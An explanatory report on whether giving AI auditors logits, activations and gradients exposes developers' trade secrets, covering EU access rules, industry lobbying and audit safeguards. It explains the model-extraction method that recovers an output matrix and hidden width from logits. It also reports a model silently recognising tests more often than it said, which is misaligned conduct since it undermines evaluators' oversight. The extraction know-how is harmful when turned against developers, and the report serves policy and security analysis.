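# How much proprietary information AI models leak through logits, activations and gradients

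## What logits, activations and gradients are, and who can see them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. Companies that sell the leading models mostly keep the weights on their own servers. Customers send text through an API, an interface that lets one program query another, and get text back. The companies also say little about how they design their models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, leaves out the model's architecture, size, hardware and training data. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) note that developers usually justify this secrecy on grounds of competition, because the models cost so much to train, and safety,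 because a model is easier to attack when attackers know more about it.

Outside auditors, who test models for dangerous abilities and hidden faults, often want to see more than a model's text. They ask for logits, activations and gradients, which are numbers a computer can calculate while running or training the model. Developers worry that these numbers would help a competitor rebuild the model.

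### One token through the network

Software first cuts the text, for example "The capital of France is", into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's openly released LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4's has about 100,000. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's list separately. The list a layer produces for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer. Its length, the hidden dimension, is the model's width (4,096 to 8,192 in LLaMA, depending on the version), and the number of layers is the model's depth.

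To predict the next token, the model needs only the final hidden state of the last token in the text. Call it h. The model multiplies h by one last weight matrix, the output matrix W, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The entries of z are the logits, one raw score for each token that could come next. A function known as softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total for all tokens:

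pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Two-number hidden states are enough to show the arithmetic. Let h = (2, 1), and let the vocabulary hold only three tokens.

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.867 | −0.14 |
| Lyon | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.117 | −2.14 |
| the | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.016 | −4.14 |

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, most often "Paris", adds it to the text and runs the model again. Customers can usually adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. At temperature 2, the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.67 and that of "Lyon" rises to 0.24.

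Log-probabilities, the logarithms in the last column, carry almost the same information as logits. The value for "Paris" is 2 higher than the value for "Lyon" in both columns. Adding 10 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so someone who has the log-probability of every token knows every logit up to a shared constant.

### Activations and gradients

An activation is any number that a model computes while it processes an input. Unlike weights, activations change with the text. Engineers usually read them by copying the hidden state as it leaves a layer. In the widest LLaMA model, this gives 8,192 numbers per token at each layer. In the example, the two entries of h are activations. Logits are technically activations too, but most people use the word only for values deeper in the network.

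A gradient measures how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Audits and attacks involve two kinds of gradient, which expose different information.

An input gradient measures how a model's output changes with small changes in its input or in an internal activation. Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so for a language model the researcher has to start from the embeddings or a later hidden state. Suppose the logit for "Paris" equals 2 times the first entry of h plus 1 times the second. If the first entry rises a little, the logit rises by twice as much. The gradient is (2, 1), which is the row for "Paris" in W. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) builds on the same fact, that the derivative of a linear function is its weight. But a gradient from the output back to an early layer mixes the weights of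 all the layers between, and because those layers are not linear, it changes with the text.

Parameter gradients, which are used in training, measure how a loss, a measure of the model's error on given data, changes with small changes in the weights. For language models the usual loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token, which is 0.14 in the example if "Paris" is correct. At each training step the developer computes the gradient of the loss for a batch of text and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient for the "Paris" row of W is (0.867 − 1) × h, about (−0.27, −0.13), and for the "Lyon" row it is 0.117 × h, about (0.23, 0.12). Because both are multiples of h, the parameter gradient at this last layer reveals activations, which depend on the input text, whereas the input gradient of a logit reveals weights. A complete parameter gradient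 has as many entries as the model has weights.

### Who can see what

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can query the model and read its output, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model generates before its answer. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as log-probabilities, logits or certain activations, and may let the evaluator fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on data the evaluator chooses. White-box access covers all activations, gradients and logits, and lets the evaluator alter the model's internal states and fine-tune it towards any objective.

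Other writers define these terms differently, which can cause confusion. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI that Google supported, counts the weights and the training data as part of white-box access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer white-box tools through an API, so that the weights never leave its servers. A company that takes "white-box" to mean "a copy of the weights" may be refusing something that nobody asked for. "Grey-box" is defined even more loosely. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on model stealing and defences against it, uses the word for an attacker who already knows the architecture. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the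 typical grey-box investigator is a business that runs someone else's model and has its logs and prompts, but not its internals.

Paying customers have black-box access plus one number, a log-probability. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return it only for the token that the software drew. Most have also withdrawn logit bias, a setting that let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. In the example, a customer would receive "Paris" and −0.14, but no log-probability for "Lyon" unless a later draw produced it. Customers can also time the responses, which is hard for a provider to prevent.

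*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same public access as ordinary users. A few government institutes had tried deeper access, including to chains of thought and internal documents, but grey-box and white-box access remained very limited. But in early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the evaluation group query their most capable internal models, showed it raw chains of thought and shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR's summary of what it received doesn't mention activations or gradients.

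A developer's employees can see all of this data, at least on the teams that need it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives an example of how the difference between employees' and outsiders' access can affect a safety test. Models sometimes behave better when a prompt looks like a test, so evaluators check the chain of thought for remarks that show a model has noticed. In Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, such remarks appeared at a rate of 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's staff also examined the activations and found signs of the same recognition, without any remark, at a rate of 6.5 per cent. An outside evaluator with only the text could not have found those cases. Apollo Research makes its money from such evaluations, so it has an interest in better access, but the figures are Anthropic's own.

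European rules may eventually narrow the gap, but it is unclear how far. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, lists activations, gradients and logits as examples of adequate access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code as promising this access to independent external evaluators. Apollo Research describes the list as applying to in-house evaluators, and wants external evaluators to have the same access. Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Neither the Institute's summary nor Apollo's makes clear which gradients the list covers, although input gradients and parameter gradients reveal quite different information.

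### What it means to extract a model

Model extraction means recovering a model's weights, architecture or behaviour from whatever access one has. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two goals. Accuracy means that the copy does the original's job well, while fidelity means that it gives the same answers as the original, including the mistakes. If the original names Lyon as the capital of France, an accurate copy should answer "Paris" and a faithful one "Lyon".

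Perfect fidelity is functional equivalence, in which two models give the same output on every possible input. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov use a measurable version. Models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if, on an input drawn from that set, their outputs differ by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. When ε and δ are both very small, the copy can replace the original on inputs drawn from that set.

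Accuracy is the easier goal. A rival can train a new model on the original's answers, a method known as distillation, without learning any of the original's weights. To get high fidelity, attackers usually have to try to recover the weights. Jagielski and colleagues did this for two-layer networks using only inputs and outputs, but they also proved that any such attack is impractical against some networks. Their proof uses a network whose output is zero except on a tiny fraction of inputs. An attacker can't tell what the network does on those inputs until a query happens to include one, and the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the network's width. The proof applies only to attackers limited to inputs and outputs. Jagielski and colleagues cite other researchers who avoided this limit by measuring the power consumption of the chip running a network, and who recovered a functionally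 equivalent copy. Developers therefore have some reason to treat access to a model's internals as a different kind of risk from a large number of queries.

An attack can also succeed in part. Oliynyk and colleagues list the architecture, the learned weights and the training settings as separate things to steal, and even learning only the hidden dimension reveals part of the architecture. Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the output matrix W of two OpenAI models but none of the layers beneath it. They still class the attack as high-fidelity because it yields actual weights and not just similar behaviour.

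They recovered W "up to symmetries", which means they could not distinguish it from certain other weights that give the same outputs. Suppose a network has one input x and two neurons. Neuron A computes 2x, neuron B computes x − 1, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The network's output is 3A + 5B. For x = 2, A gives 4 and B gives 1, so the output is 17. If the neurons swap places, so that the first computes x − 1 and the second 2x, and the output weights change from (3, 5) to (5, 3), the output is 5 × 1 + 3 × 4, which is again 17. The two networks give the same output for every other x as well, even though their weight files differ in every position. Doubling the weight going into neuron A and halving the weight coming out also leaves the output unchanged.

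An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell such networks apart, and so can at best identify the family they belong to, not which one is the developer's. The output matrix is ambiguous in the same way. In the earlier example, swapping the two entries of h and the two columns of W leaves every logit unchanged.

When an attacker recovers a whole network up to symmetries, the remaining ambiguity doesn't protect the developer, because the copy computes exactly what the original does. A single recovered matrix can't run without the layers that produce h, so its value is in what it reveals about the model's design.

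### What the dispute turns on

Developers argue that an auditor, or a thief who gets into an auditor's systems, could use logits, activations and gradients to reconstruct parts of a model that cost a great deal to build. Advocates of deeper audits reply that paying customers can already learn some of the same things through the API, and that an auditor can work with internals on the developer's servers without taking copies.

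Unlimited gradients at every layer could reveal far more than a few activations from one layer, so a fair estimate of the loss has to include how many numbers the auditor receives and what anyone could reconstruct from them. It also has to exclude what a customer could have found out anyway, at a price that a serious competitor would pay. Commercial value is a separate question, because trade secret law protects information whose secrecy is worth something, and a model's width may be worth much less than its weights or the recipe for its training data. The two sides also disagree about whether query limits, supervised sessions and confidentiality agreements can keep what an auditor sees from reaching a rival.

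## The case that deeper access would give trade secrets away

Developers first made this argument to explain why they weren't publishing details of their models. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" as a reason for withholding such details in its 2023 GPT-4 report. Google left similar details out of its report that year on PaLM 2, another large language model. Carlini and colleagues quote Google's statement that details of the model's size and architecture are "withheld from external publication".

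Those statements were about what anyone could read. Far fewer people see information shared with an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, so developers needed a separate argument for turning auditors away. They presented much of that argument in Brussels and Berlin, in response to two sets of European rules.

### What companies told European officials

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI went through several drafts before the European Commission released it in July 2025. The second draft would have required developers to give third-party evaluators grey-box access, white-box access and what the drafters called "non-restrictive" access. A group of model developers replied in an unsigned paper marked confidential, the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* (2025). The paper is public because Google's German subsidiary filed it in Germany's lobbying register.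 The register entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), gives 25 February 2025 as the date the paper went to the federal digital ministry.

The companies wrote that the access measures "remain a red line for us" because of the risks to security and intellectual property. They wanted outside access limited to APIs. They also argued that opening a model's internals to evaluators could conflict with the draft's security rules. But they weakened this argument by asking the drafters to delete two measures on protecting stored weights, because they said existing law already covered those measures. Some of their requests had little to do with secrecy. For instance, they wanted evaluators to have no right to publish results, because publication might discourage companies from cooperating.

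The paper is most useful for its list of what developers regard as trade secrets: a model's parameter count, how its architecture departs from standard practice, and a description of each stage of its training. The companies offered to place a model in a size band instead of giving the exact count. They thought test procedures and results would probably contain trade secrets too. Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) gives the same examples of architecture and training stages, partly in the same sentences, so the two papers are better read as one shared position than as two independent judgements. Two months later, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Microsoft added to the list its methods for making synthetic data (training material that a model generates). It was willing to describe how its architectural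 choices affect a model's behaviour, but not how the architecture differs from the standard one.

That distinction makes commercial sense because anyone can observe a model's behaviour by using the product, whereas a list of the design changes that worked would save a competitor from testing all the ones that didn't.

Trade associations made the same complaint more broadly. In March 2025, Boniface de Champris of the technology lobby group CCIA said that the transparency and copyright duties in the Code's third draft "would threaten trade secrets" (Euronews, 2025). Google agreed to sign the final Code in July, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets "could chill European model development and deployments" (Euronews, 2025).

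The argument resumed in 2026, when the Commission drafted rules for its own evaluations under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The draft listed API access, source code, model weights, the power to "inspect and modify" a model's system state, and every level of access the developer's employees have. CCIA Europe (2026), the Brussels arm of the same lobby group, replied that API access should be the preferred method and that anything further could expose "extremely sensitive proprietary information and trade secrets".

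BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, focused on the weights. It argued that a legal duty to hand them over would contradict regulators' expectation that developers keep them under strict control. It also warned that other governments, including hostile ones or ones with poor security, could then cite the European rule to demand the same. BSA objected less to access to system state. It asked the Commission to delete the word "modify" but proposed wording that kept the power to inspect. If system state includes activations, which would be the natural reading, BSA was willing to let evaluators read them.

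The European Commission kept nearly all of the list. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says it may request weights, source code and employee-level access where these are appropriate to an evaluation's objectives. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Its access powers belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints. The regulation gives private auditors no right of access, so they still depend on what developers agree to.

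### How extra numbers could become a copy of the model

None of these submissions explains how an evaluator would work out a trade secret from activations or gradients. Charnock and colleagues, who want evaluators to have more access, give a clearer account. They write that white-box access "carries the most significant security risks", because activations and gradients make it easier for evaluators to reverse engineer a model.

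Each deeper level of access gives the evaluator more numbers for every token. The largest LLaMA model, which can stand in for a commercial one, has about 65 billion weights, and each of its 80 layers produces 8,192 numbers per token.

| What the outsider receives | How many numbers |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen token | 1 per token |
| All logits | 32,000 per token |
| Hidden states after every layer | 655,360 per token |
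| Complete parameter gradient | about 65 billion per batch of text |

Each of these numbers depends on the weights, so each gives an attacker an equation with the weights as unknowns. In general, finding 65 billion unknowns takes about 65 billion equations. An attacker who gets one log-probability per token would need 65 billion tokens. With the hidden states from every layer, the attacker would need only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Activations from neighbouring layers would also let the attacker work on one layer at a time.

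This count favours the developers' case because it assumes that every number adds new information and that somebody can solve the equations, which is much harder for a deep non-linear network than for a simple one. But it explains why a developer might see a few days of white-box access as more dangerous than years of ordinary use.

Researchers have already recovered parameters from such numbers in some settings. Charnock and colleagues cite Milli and colleagues (2018) for recovering internal parameters, Carlini and colleagues for embedding layers, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021) for weights. Charnock and colleagues don't say which kind of gradient they mean, but they describe gradients as "training signals", which suggests parameter gradients.

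After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about their attack, both companies changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. These changes are better evidence of real concern than a consultation response, because they limited features the companies had offered to paying customers.

A developer also has to judge the risk of attacks that nobody has invented yet. Carlini and colleagues warn that extensions of their method might recover more than a model's last layer. If an auditor stores a model's activations, anyone who later obtains the files can try newer methods on them.

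### What a leak would cost

A company can't undo the theft of a model's weights the way it can change a stolen password. Even if it trains a new model, the thief still has the old one without having paid for the training. BSA describes weights as a high-value target for governments and organised crime, and cites a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND that catalogued 38 ways of attacking them. If an auditor held a copy of the weights, a thief would have a second place to steal them from. Stored activations or gradients would create the same risk, to a lesser degree, if someone could use them to rebuild part of the model.

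Theft would also remove safeguards against misuse. A developer can screen prompts, watch for abuse and close accounts when a model runs on its own servers. Someone who steals a copy can run it without these controls and fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. Developers can therefore argue that secrecy protects the public as well as their profits. Even partial knowledge of a model could help someone attack the deployed original.

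Charnock and colleagues describe several ways in which an evaluator could cause harm without taking any weights:

- Log-probabilities could reveal parts of the architecture, such as the hidden dimension.
- Evaluators who fine-tune a model or test its safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen prompts and answers, learn which tricks get past them. Attackers could use those notes if they leaked, and so could a dishonest evaluator.
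- A malicious evaluator could use a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, to help with a cyberattack.
- Documents about a company's security architecture could help an intruder.
- Worrying test results could damage the company's reputation if they became public.

They add that if an evaluator learned and leaked a developer's methods for selecting training data, competitors could copy them. The same applies to the design of its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

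Several of these risks have little to do with logits, activations or gradients. Charnock and colleagues count access to the helpful-only model as black-box access, since the evaluator still sees only text. They count the ability to switch off safety classifiers the same way. Evaluators learn about training-data methods and security plans from documents and conversations. A developer that withheld activations but agreed to the rest would still face most of these risks.

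Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably contain the risks. Their list still helps the developers' case, because they had no commercial reason to exaggerate it. Brundage and his co-authors, who also support audits, accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details relevant to safety and security are "legitimately confidential". They propose audits partly because companies shouldn't have to publish such details.

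### What auditors carry between companies

Some of what auditors learn is tacit knowledge, practical understanding that people gain through experience and may not be able to write down. After a few weeks inside a company, an experienced evaluator may know which training methods its engineers trust, which ideas they abandoned and roughly how they divide their computing power. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several developers could unintentionally pass this knowledge on.

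CCIA Europe raised the same problem with the Commission, objecting that the draft rules would let one expert evaluate several competing developers, which could lead to unintended leaks of trade secrets. It also worried that companies advised by the same expert might end up with the same security weaknesses.

Competing developers will find it hard to avoid sharing outside evaluators. Microsoft told German officials in 2025 that few outside experts could assess this kind of risk. In early 2026, METR worked inside four direct competitors at once. The final EU rules let the Commission appoint the same person to evaluate several companies, although when it judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider earlier appointments and the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

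Ordinary safeguards work poorly against leaks through an auditor's memory. A developer can delete an auditor's account and search the auditor's laptop, but it can't make the auditor forget that a certain approach failed. If the auditor later suggests to a rival that a similar plan looks unpromising, the rival saves months of work, and perhaps nobody, not even the auditor, notices that a secret was disclosed. A confidentiality agreement forbids this, but the developer would struggle to prove a breach.

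CCIA Europe and Charnock and colleagues both raise this problem, but neither gives an example of an AI auditor leaking knowledge in this way. Such a leak would be hard to detect, so the lack of examples is little evidence either way. Brundage and his co-authors propose that auditors interview staff and examine training processes and the allocation of computing power. An auditor would probably learn more of commercial value from that than from activations. If so, the tacit-knowledge argument is more a reason to be careful about who carries out an audit and whom they talk to than a reason to withhold logits or gradients.

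### The facts the case depends on

The part of the developers' case that concerns model internals depends on four factual claims:

- Attacks that recover parameters from small networks or single layers must also work on the large models now in commercial use, with no more queries and no more numbers per query than an audit would allow.
- The auditor must receive something that a competitor couldn't already get by paying for the API and studying or copying the model's answers.
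- What an attacker could reconstruct must be worth a serious competitor's money.
- The information must be able to leave the audit despite the developer's controls, whether through theft, a dishonest auditor or careless storage.

The tacit-knowledge argument doesn't need the first claim. Even if every extraction attack failed, an auditor could still remember what the engineers said.

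## The case that audits add little exposure

People who want deeper audits have two replies to the developers. One is that a developer can let auditors work with a model's internals and still make a leak unlikely. The other is that a leak would give a competitor little that it couldn't already get as a paying customer. A short formula shows how the replies fit together:

expected added loss = p × [V(API + audit) − V(API)]

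Here p is the chance that a rival obtains what the auditor saw. V(API) is the value to the rival of everything it can learn as a customer, and V(API + audit) is the value of that plus the audit material. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival could build a copy worth $100 million by studying the model's answers, and that the auditor's files would raise the copy's value to $110 million. If p is 1 per cent, the audit adds an expected loss of $100,000. If the files instead let the rival rebuild the whole model, worth $1 billion, the added expected loss would be $9 million.

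Advocates who trust safeguards argue that p is small, while those who point to the API argue that the difference in brackets is small. Showing that either number is close to zero would be enough.

### Auditing without taking the weights

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose "de facto white-box" access as a safeguard. Auditors run whatever analysis they like on the real model through an API but cannot copy its parameters. They can still use gradient-based attacks, study activations and fine-tune the model. Copying the parameters is the only technique in the paper's comparison that they lose relative to full white-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues point out that OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API, so outsiders were changing weights that they never saw.

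Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms at the developer's offices for auditors who need more freedom than an API allows. They compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They argue that with such measures and suitable contracts, the risk of a leak would be comparable to risks that companies already accept.

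Casper and colleagues concede that keeping the weights on the server isn't sufficient, because an auditor might reconstruct them from other numbers. Their example is the product of a weight and the activation it multiplies. If an auditor sees that the product is 6 and knows that the activation is 3, the weight must be 2. They also think developers don't need to keep every weight secret, since a small subset would probably reveal little of importance. A developer therefore has to examine each kind of number an auditor requests, and Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. They call it an open research problem to design an API that is both secure and flexible enough for auditors.

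The 2024 claim was about what developers could build. Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* could cite one relevant trial. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tested software for running evaluations without revealing either side's secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Brundage and his co-authors rely more on precedents from other industries. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, to security specialists hired to break into their systems, and to firms that may want to buy them. Potential buyers are the closest parallel because they are often competitors. Companies handle this conflict with a "clean team", which may read the confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information would be useful.

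### Auditors compared with employees

A developer already trusts its staff with its secrets. Casper and colleagues argue that rules like those for financial auditors, backed by penalties, could make AI auditors no riskier than employees. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass tacit knowledge to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. An engineer who joins a rival may have years of experience at the company, while an auditor may have spent only a few weeks there.

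The argument rests on plausibility, because it includes no figures for leaks by employees or auditors. It also can't show that auditors add no risk, because any risk they pose comes on top of the risk from the developer's employees. But the increase could be small. If 1,000 employees can see certain information, and six auditors are each as likely to leak it as an employee, the total risk rises by 0.6 per cent.

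The assumption that auditors are only as likely to leak as employees is open to doubt. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that, without outside legal rules, companies may not be able to give auditors the same incentives as employees to follow protective measures. Employees usually want to keep their jobs, and many own shares in the company. Auditors are supposed to have no such ties. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially. The independence that makes auditors credible therefore removes some of the reasons employees have to keep secrets, although an auditor caught leaking would probably lose access to every other developer too.

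By autumn 2026, evaluators were asking for the same access as employees. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, some of whom work for evaluators that would benefit, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators who work inside a company to have the access of its "highly privileged employees", except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. To protect intellectual property, they would let the company remove it from published findings for a limited time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published eleven days later, also calls for access equivalent to an employee's.

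Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of an audit Anthropic agreed to in October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, including the architecture of its models.

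This is the best evidence so far that a leading developer considers the risk manageable. However, Anthropic chose the evaluator and limited what the public could read. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Redaction keeps this information from the public, but METR's staff still know it.

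Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing people familiar with the negotiations, reports that companies worry about this. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two AI companies at the same time. That would make evaluators more like employees, who normally work for one developer at a time, but it would also spread a small number of experts more thinly.

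OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, and in November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the promise.

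### What an audit adds to what customers can buy

The second reply, which doesn't depend on trusting anyone, is that a competitor can already get some proprietary information without an auditor, through an ordinary API account. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people with this access can work out some of a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data and distil its abilities into another model.

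On this argument, an audit's exposure should be measured by how much more a competitor could reconstruct with the audit material than without it, for the same money, and not by everything the auditor sees. An auditor who reads a million of the model's answers adds almost no exposure by this measure if customers can generate similar answers. Customers don't receive activations, so sharing those does reveal something new, but they add little commercial value unless someone can use them to recover weights, build a better copy or learn a valuable design secret.

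After recovering the last layer of two OpenAI models, Carlini and colleagues wrote that learning this layer appeared to have "no immediate practical consequences". They then asked, but did not settle, whether attacks that recover exact parameters threaten developers more than distillation and other approximate copying already do.

Whether exact extraction is a greater threat than distillation probably depends on how much of the model an attack recovers. A rival that distils a model gets a working product, although it has to supply and train a model of its own, and the copy may fail on tasks that its training examples didn't cover. One exact layer can't run on its own, so a rival that recovered only that would clearly do better to distil. A rival that recovered every layer would have the original model, including abilities that nobody had thought to copy, and would save the cost of training.

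The comparison with customers also has weaknesses. Auditors often test a model before customers can use it, so even its text is new information until release. They may also see versions that are never released, such as a helpful-only model. Developers also decide what customers get, and most providers now return fewer log-probabilities than they once did, so an audit that includes logits adds more exposure today than it would have in 2023.

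### Where the two replies could fail

An audit causes the developer a serious loss only if the safeguards fail and the leaked information goes beyond what any customer could collect. Thieves who stole an auditor's files would do the developer little harm if the files held only what customers could collect. Parameter gradients might reveal far more than any customer can learn, but the developer might still lose nothing if the gradients never left its servers.

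Broader access tends to increase both the value of what an auditor could take and the difficulty of checking what leaves. Casper and colleagues accept that more comprehensive API access may make it easier to reconstruct a model. If an auditor can run any program and take away any result, the developer also has a harder time spotting proprietary material in the output.

Both replies are weakest for tacit knowledge, because customers can't buy it and developers can't use a server to withhold it. The advocates can then rely only on contracts and the comparison with employees. They have a stronger case for logits, activations and gradients, since a developer can restrict what its servers return and researchers can test how much someone could learn from the returned numbers.

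### The cruxes

Someone who accepted the general arguments on both sides would still need answers to four questions before deciding how much an audit exposes:

- What does each signal reveal? Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the last layer from a model's outputs, because the layers beneath it are not linear. An auditor with activations can already see inside those layers, so that obstacle may not protect them. The two kinds of gradient need separate tests.

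- How much of it does the auditor take away? In one of their experiments, Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four language models, using at most 3,000 queries per model, and found that access to a single hidden layer gave most of the benefit. Suppose an auditor did the same with the largest LLaMA model and kept one hidden state of 8,192 numbers per query. The files would hold about 25 million numbers, or 0.04 per cent of the number of weights. If the auditor kept the hidden states for every token at all 80 layers, and each query and answer ran to 500 tokens, the files would hold about 980 billion numbers, roughly 15 times the number of weights. The two audits would use the same queries, so a limit on queries alone would not separate them.

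- Which assets are worth stealing? Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, because it sets out the steps for making one. Anthropic likewise names computing power and training information as commercially sensitive. Architecture seems to matter too, at least while a model is current. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width of its GPT-3.5 models, but let them publish the widths of three older models that it had retired.

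- Do the limits hold in practice? A developer can cap the numbers its API returns, but a determined auditor might combine many permitted answers into something the developer meant to withhold. Contracts and supervision have to work on people as well. Anthropic began giving METR's team employee-like access only in October 2026, so there is almost no record yet of how well such arrangements keep secrets.

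## What output probabilities reveal about a model's last layer

Someone who collects a model's full logits for enough different prompts can calculate the model's width and recover its output matrix up to a change of coordinates. Two research groups showed this independently in 2024, and one of them recovered the matrices of two models that OpenAI was then selling. The method uses basic linear algebra, and a small example can show nearly all of it.

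### Why logits give away the width

A model computes its logits z by multiplying its last hidden state h by a weight matrix W. In the largest LLaMA model, h has 8,192 numbers and z has 32,000, so the logits have at most 8,192 degrees of freedom. Anyone who knows W and 8,192 of the logits can usually calculate the rest.

Suppose an outsider writes the logits from many prompts side by side, as the columns of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix whose columns are the hidden states for the same prompts, then

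Q = WH

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them can be made by scaling and adding the others. A product such as Q can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, and H has only as many rows as the hidden dimension. The rank of Q therefore can't exceed the hidden dimension, however many prompts the outsider tries.

Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. In 2018, Yang and colleagues described how it prevents a model with a narrow hidden state from producing every possible pattern of next-token probabilities. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the bottleneck also distorts the gradients that reach the rest of the model during training. The bottleneck matters to outsiders because it lets them infer the hidden state's width from the model's outputs.

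The earlier example can be extended to five tokens and three prompts, still with a hidden dimension of two:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (2, 1) | Prompt 2, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 3, h = (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Lyon | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| the | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rome | (1, 2) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| a | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The outsider sees only the 15 logits and tries to write the third column as x times the first plus y times the second. The Paris row requires 5x + 4y = 3 and the Lyon row requires 3x + 3y = 3, so x = −1 and y = 2. The same values fit the other three rows: −1 + 4 = 3 for "the", −4 + 10 = 6 for "Rome" and −2 + 2 = 0 for "a". The third column is therefore a combination of the first two, and the column from a fourth prompt would be too. The rank is two, which is the hidden dimension. In a model with a larger hidden dimension, the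 last three rows would almost certainly not have fitted.

If an API returns log-probabilities, each column is shifted by its own unknown constant. The outsider can remove the shift by subtracting each column's average from its entries. Here the average is 3 in every column, and after the subtraction the third column is still twice the second minus the first.

### From singular values to the output matrix

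Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Attackers therefore use the singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions in which a matrix's columns spread out and gives each direction a singular value that measures the size of the spread. The singular values of the table above are about 12.9, 2.8 and 0. Rounding errors would make the last a very small positive number, but the sharp drop after the second value would still show that the hidden dimension is two.

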